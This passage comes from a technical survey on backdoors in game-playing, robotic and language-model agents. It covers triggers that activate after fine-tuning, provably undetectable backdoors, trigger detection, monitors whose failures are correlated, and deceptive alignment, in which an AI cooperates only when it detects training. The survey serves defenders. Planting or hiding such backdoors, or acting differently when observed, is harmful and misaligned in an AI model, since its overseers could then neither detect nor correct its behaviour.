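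SFT had the opposite effect here. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. The backdoor began to work once SFT taught the model that format. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss a backdoor that starts working later, and would need to repeat the tests after each training stage to catch it.

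These rates are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, while Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per prompt. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could come from an average of 8% per attempt. But the rate over 32 attempts may be more relevant for an agent that encounters the same trigger many times.

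The 92.7% success rate was for an in-distribution trigger, meaning ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The rate was 10.5% for a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Success with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

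### What carries over from games and robotics

Provenance checks work for text and model weights as they do for game recordings. They are harder to apply to pretraining data, because much of it comes from websites whose authors are unknown. Giving suspect data less weight can also be used with language models, as robust DPO shows.

Most filters and trigger searches do not transfer directly to language models. The safe-subspace filter needs observations with a fixed number of values, whereas a prompt can have any length. Small changes are also harder to define for text. Making a pixel slightly brighter barely alters a picture, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts, and removing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Guarantees that rely on adding a little noise to each observation therefore don't apply directly. Trigger searches must also cover far more possibilities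 than in games. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts.

Detectors that learn a normal range may flag many of the requests sent to a language model, because users send new ones every day. A Breakout agent, by contrast, sees similar screens all the time.

Partition and vote would require training dozens of language models, and two uncompromised models rarely write the same paragraph. Voting could still work when there are only a few choices, such as whether an agent should run a particular command.

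Shields transfer best to agents that issue commands, because a program can check each command before it runs. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, giving it only the permissions it needs, and requiring a person to confirm risky operations. An agent that repairs software may need to run tests but has no reason to send files to an unknown address. A rule against sending them would block a backdoor that steals files, but not one that writes subtly flawed code, because the agent's job is to write code.

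## Why situations nobody has tested remain a limit

In games, robotics and language models, a defender observes a policy in some situations and wants to predict how it will act in others. That prediction relies on an assumption, and an attacker can look for a trigger that violates it.

### What clean runs leave open

An honest policy and a backdoor policy that agree on every state in the support take the same actions from the same starting states, so their clean runs have the same distribution. A test that uses only those runs must therefore flag the two policies equally often:

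$$\Pr(\text{test flags } \pi^{\dagger}) = \Pr(\text{test flags } \pi^{*})$$

If a test catches the backdoor policy 90% of the time, it also rejects the honest one 90% of the time.

Suppose the delivery robot could meet 20 forks that never came up in testing, each with two corridors. About a million policies ($2^{20}$) match all the test runs and differ only at these forks. At any one fork, half of them take corridor A and half take B. More failure-free runs that miss these forks tighten the bound on the failure rate, but they don't rule out any of these policies. To predict what the robot will do at a new fork, the defender needs an assumption that rules some of them out.

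### Four common assumptions

| Assumption | What the defender could then conclude | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is smooth | It acts almost the same way near a tested state | A very steep network, or an exact rule attached to it |
| Triggers are small | Added noise will drown the trigger | A floor marker or any other object that fills part of the image |
| Triggers lie outside normal data | A filter or novelty alarm will catch them | In-distribution triggers, such as the missing Breakout tile |
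| Triggers cause a sharp fall in return | A search that follows falling reward will find them | Behaviour that costs little, or a trigger that works only on an exact match |

Under the smoothness condition of Bharti and colleagues, the change in action probabilities is at most $L$ times the change in the observation. Switching from certainly taking action A to certainly taking action B changes the probabilities by a total of 2, so a trigger has to move the observation by at least $2/L$. This minimum is 2 if $L = 1$, but only 0.01 if $L = 200$. A supplier who plants a backdoor also controls $L$, and can make it large enough to allow a small trigger.

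Smoothness doesn't make complete testing feasible either. A defender needs ten test values to come within 0.05 of every possible value of one measurement between 0 and 1. At the same spacing, covering every combination of eight measurements takes $10^8$ tests, and covering the 160 numbers that the mobile-network controller receives takes $10^{160}$.

The assumption about return underlies searches such as *PolicyCleanse*, which could overlook a trigger that merely sends the robot down corridor B.

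### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

A defender who has the weights can calculate the policy's action in any state without waiting for that state to occur, so the argument about clean runs no longer applies. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to search the states. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a search can be computationally infeasible for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

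In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The supplier keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the decision on any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

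In the black-box version, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, the same tool that suppliers use to sign datasets. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes its answer. Only somebody with the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it cannot find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

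Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. That person might notice the check but still could not find an input that activates it. A formal verifier would have the same problem, because producing a counterexample would amount to forging a signature. It would probably run out of time and return "unknown".

The white-box version of the guarantee holds even when the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes it as strictly stronger than the black-box version, since a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one kind, random Fourier features, the hidden layer applies cosine functions with fixed random weights, and training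 adjusts only the output layer. To plant the backdoor, the supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

A tester would have to distinguish ordinary random numbers from ones with a hidden periodic pattern. This task, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The other network uses the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Its guarantee depends on sparse PCA being hard, where the task is to find a few coordinates with a faint shared pattern in otherwise random data.

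The white-box trigger is easier to steal than one based on signatures. It is activated by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the key. Seeing inputs triggered with signatures doesn't help anyone make new ones.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that the backdoor in the Fourier construction, though hidden, gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does.

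Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors in deep networks are hard to detect even for a tester with unlimited time. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. The tester's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 0.1 when the layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100. Unlike an ordinary trigger, the backdoor's key leaves the output almost the same even though it changes the input, so an agent with such a backdoor would fail to react to one particular change in what it observes.

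Other constructions work for networks in general, including language models, but they need indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. On the practical side, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes provable guarantees from constructions that have only got past selected defences in experiments.

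### What transfers from classifiers to policies

A policy that chooses between two corridors from one observation is a classifier, so a supplier could give it a backdoor triggered by a signature check. Running the policy in an efficient simulator only submits many inputs to it, and no such test could expose the backdoor. This limits the defender more than the argument about clean runs does, because it holds even if the tester invents observations that the clean environment never produces.

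The attacker still has to get a valid signature into the observation, which is easy if the agent reads text or files but much harder if the agent is a robot whose camera views a floor marker from changing angles and in changing light. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make a signature tolerate some noise, but they did not test this on a physical system.

The white-box proof also seems to apply to a two-action policy with the same random cosine layer. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is an efficient calculation that starts from random numbers. If a tester could tell the clean policy from the backdoored one, they could use the same calculation to tell the two sets of random numbers apart, which the theorem assumes is infeasible. The 2022 theorem does not cover most deep reinforcement-learning agents, because they train all their layers.

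*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who edits the connections of a policy network. On clean inputs, the edited policy has the same expected return as the original would have with some of its connections removed. That return is close to the original's if the removed connections had small weights. This limits what a defender can learn by measuring returns, but somebody could still notice the edit in the weights.

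Language models are policies too, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* cites a backdoor construction for them that falls between the two versions. No efficient search can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights, but an inspector may be able to tell that the model contains something unusual.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

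They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, then has it add the two results. Working modulo 100 with $x = 37$, $y = 25$ and $u = 80$, the program returns 17 and 45, which add up to 62. Each question looks random, so an error planted at 37 + 25 doesn't affect the answer. The chance of at least one wrong answer among the three is at most 45%. Repeating the procedure with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

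A similar method works when the right answer is a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a supplied model should predict travel times of 2 seconds per metre, but an attacker has made it return 400 seconds for a 20-metre corridor. The defender queries the model at 5 and 12 metres instead, gets 10 and 24 seconds, and extends the line through those points to get 40 seconds at 20 metres. Repeating this with other random pairs of lengths and taking the median estimate protects against a few bad answers.

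The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas training a new linear model takes more data for each input added. But extending a line magnifies errors, so for the basic method to guarantee answers accurate to within 1 second for a model with 100 inputs, the supplied model has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a second almost everywhere.

This method queries the model at points drawn from the whole range of inputs, whereas adding noise queries it only near the given input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input makes nearby inputs give nearly the same answer, even if the model is malicious. That answer could still be wrong. As Goldwasser and colleagues explain in 2024, an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input, and averaging them then returns the attacker's answer. Most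 points drawn from the whole range lie outside the corrupted region.

All of this depends on knowing something about the correct answers. If they have no pattern, the defender gains nothing by questioning the supplied model. The 2024 paper shows that in this case, a defender who would use $k$ fresh examples and $q$ questions could instead train a model from scratch on a number of fresh examples proportional to $k + q$.

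The obstacles are greater for policies. Few tasks have a best action that is a linear function of the observation, and owners often have no examples labelled with the correct action. An agent's choices also determine which observations it receives next, but the theorems assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. The method might suit one component, such as a travel-time predictor, better than a whole policy.

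### Detecting a trigger as it appears

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked an easier question. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the input that has just arrived activates one. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ that answers yes or no.
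2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension, $d$, of the set of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the set can produce every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

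The winning method collects random inputs with the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict the answer at the input being checked. It repeats this with new samples, and the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Each sample must be small enough to usually miss the altered inputs but large enough to allow a good prediction. The proof gives an error rate of about $15d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs altered. With $d = 100$ and one altered input in a million, that is 0.15%. With $d = 1$ million and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to bring it down to 0.15%.

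This general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any set of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Small decision trees have a faster defence when every combination of yes-or-no inputs is equally likely. The defender counts the questions on the input's path through the tree. If a backdoor changes the answer for no more than one input in a trillion, the trigger's path must be at least 20 questions long in either the honest tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input follows a path that long less than 0.1% of the time, so a long path is a strong warning.

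There is a proof that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can carry out any computation of limited size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under those assumptions, an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing even when given the trigger and the full description of the function.

The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger before the honest function, they could pick an honest function that already contains a harmless special case and make the backdoored version by moving that special case elsewhere. The defender would then have no way to tell the two functions apart. An attacker who puts a marker on a floor has chosen the trigger deliberately, so the results don't cover that attack. The game also covers only single yes-or-no answers, so applying it to a policy would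 mean judging one decision at a time.

### Unfamiliar situations and honest mistakes

Runtime monitors usually detect novelty rather than triggers themselves. A stricter threshold catches more triggers but also flags more harmless changes.

In-distribution triggers make this worse, because a robot often meets some rare combination of ordinary objects, even though each particular combination seldom appears. Suppose a building contains 200 kinds of ordinary object, each in view on 1% of trips, independently of the others. Any particular three appear together about once in a million trips, but three or more of the 200 appear together on about 32% of trips. A monitor that flags every combination this rare will therefore interrupt nearly a third of trips. Most of those interruptions would be false alarms, since real triggers are much rarer. If the operator sets the monitor to allow such combinations,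 it will also allow the attacker's.

Looking inside the network may help, because a trigger that looks ordinary can still cause unusual activity. Vyas and colleagues compared the activity of 256 neurons in their lava-world agent when it could see the trigger and when it could see the goal, and found statistically significant differences. But the goal is one of the most familiar things the agent encounters. To tell triggers from harmless novelty, a defender would also need to know how those neurons respond to unfamiliar arrangements that aren't triggers.

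A policy can also fail in new conditions even if nobody tampered with it. Suppose the better corridor in every training building happened to have blue doors. The robot may have learned to follow blue doors instead of finding the better corridor, which earns the same reward in training. If so, it will go the wrong way in a building where the worse corridor has the blue doors. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the reward only under the training conditions.

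This robot behaves exactly as it would if an attacker had made blue doors its trigger, so the failure alone does not prove an attack. Training several new policies on trusted data gives some evidence. If they all follow blue doors, the training conditions are enough to explain the behaviour. If only the supplied policy does, it is reasonable to suspect an attack, but untampered training runs with different random starting weights can also produce different behaviour.

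Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because of a more worrying failure that needs no attacker. In deceptive alignment, an advanced AI system would learn to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. Their positive results may not apply to this failure, because nothing would make the "trigger" random. They also doubt defences that retrain a model to clean it, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model reached its answer, as the check on decision trees does. A developer looking for deceptive alignment would also have the full training record, which a customer facing a hostile supplier lacks.

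### Restricting use and widening tests

An operator can restrict a policy to tested conditions. If the policy fails on at most a fraction $p$ of trips in those conditions, and at most a fraction $q$ of trips fall outside them, the overall failure rate is at most $p + q$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $q = 1\%$, the bound is 1.1%. Most of it comes from $q$, which more testing in the same conditions does not reduce.

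Physical control can keep $q$ low. In a locked warehouse where staff check everything that comes in, an outsider can't easily place a marker on the floor. Software that checks whether conditions are normal has the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed triggers as any other monitor. Neither restriction excludes a trigger made of permitted boxes and cones, and both make the robot less useful.

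Testing a wider range of situations works much better against accidental faults than against triggers. If testers paint the doors at random, about half of the test buildings will expose a robot that follows blue doors, and the chance of missing the fault in ten buildings is about 0.1%. A trigger that appears in one arrangement in a billion is very unlikely to come up in any practical number of random tests. Testers can do better than chance by guessing what an attacker might use, but no efficient way of choosing tests helps if the trigger is a digital signature.

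### Retraining from trusted sources

Training a new policy removes the supplier's influence only if the defender also trusts the simulator, the code and the random numbers. In their white-box construction, Goldwasser and colleagues tampered only with the random numbers, so a customer who checked the data and the algorithm would still receive a backdoored model. The customer could supply the random numbers, or have several servers generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. A supplier can also prove that it ran the agreed calculation, though this takes considerably more work than the training itself. None of these measures helps a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the training method.

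A little fine-tuning is not a substitute for retraining a network from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent never changes. A customer could fine-tune such a network indefinitely without affecting a backdoor in it, although they would notice that the weights never changed.

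Using several suppliers doesn't guarantee safety either if the customer checks each contribution separately. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn by averaging each other's policies. In its maze demonstration, two malicious agents each train with half of an obstacle on the shortest path. Half an obstacle doesn't block the path, so each policy looks close to normal. An agent that learns from both avoids the shortest path even in a maze with no obstacle. Testing the combined policy would expose this fault, but one that misbehaved only when triggered could pass.

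Retraining on trusted data doesn't correct goal misgeneralisation. If the better corridor always has blue doors in that data too, the new robot may learn the same habit.

### Combining defences that can fail together

If a filter misses 10% of triggers and a monitor also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that the two together miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{filter misses}) \times \Pr(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

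The second factor is 10% only if the two defences fail independently. If both work by detecting unusual observations, the triggers that get past the filter are the ones most likely to get past the monitor, and the combined figure could be as high as 10%. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, the filter and the alarm used the same safe subspace, and triggers inside it defeated both.

Average miss rates can mislead even when two defences fail independently, because attackers don't pick triggers at random. Suppose there are 100 possible triggers, and each defence misses ten. If the two sets of ten are unrelated, they still have about a 67% chance of sharing at least one trigger. An attacker who can try triggers against copies of both defences needs to find only one that both miss.

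Layers help more when they depend on different things. A signed record of where the data came from doesn't depend on how a trigger looks. A shield with its own sensor blocks a forbidden action whether or not the observation seems normal. The operator also has to consider whether one person could defeat several layers at once, as a supplier could if they provided the policy, the simulator for testing it and the clean recordings for calibrating the filter.
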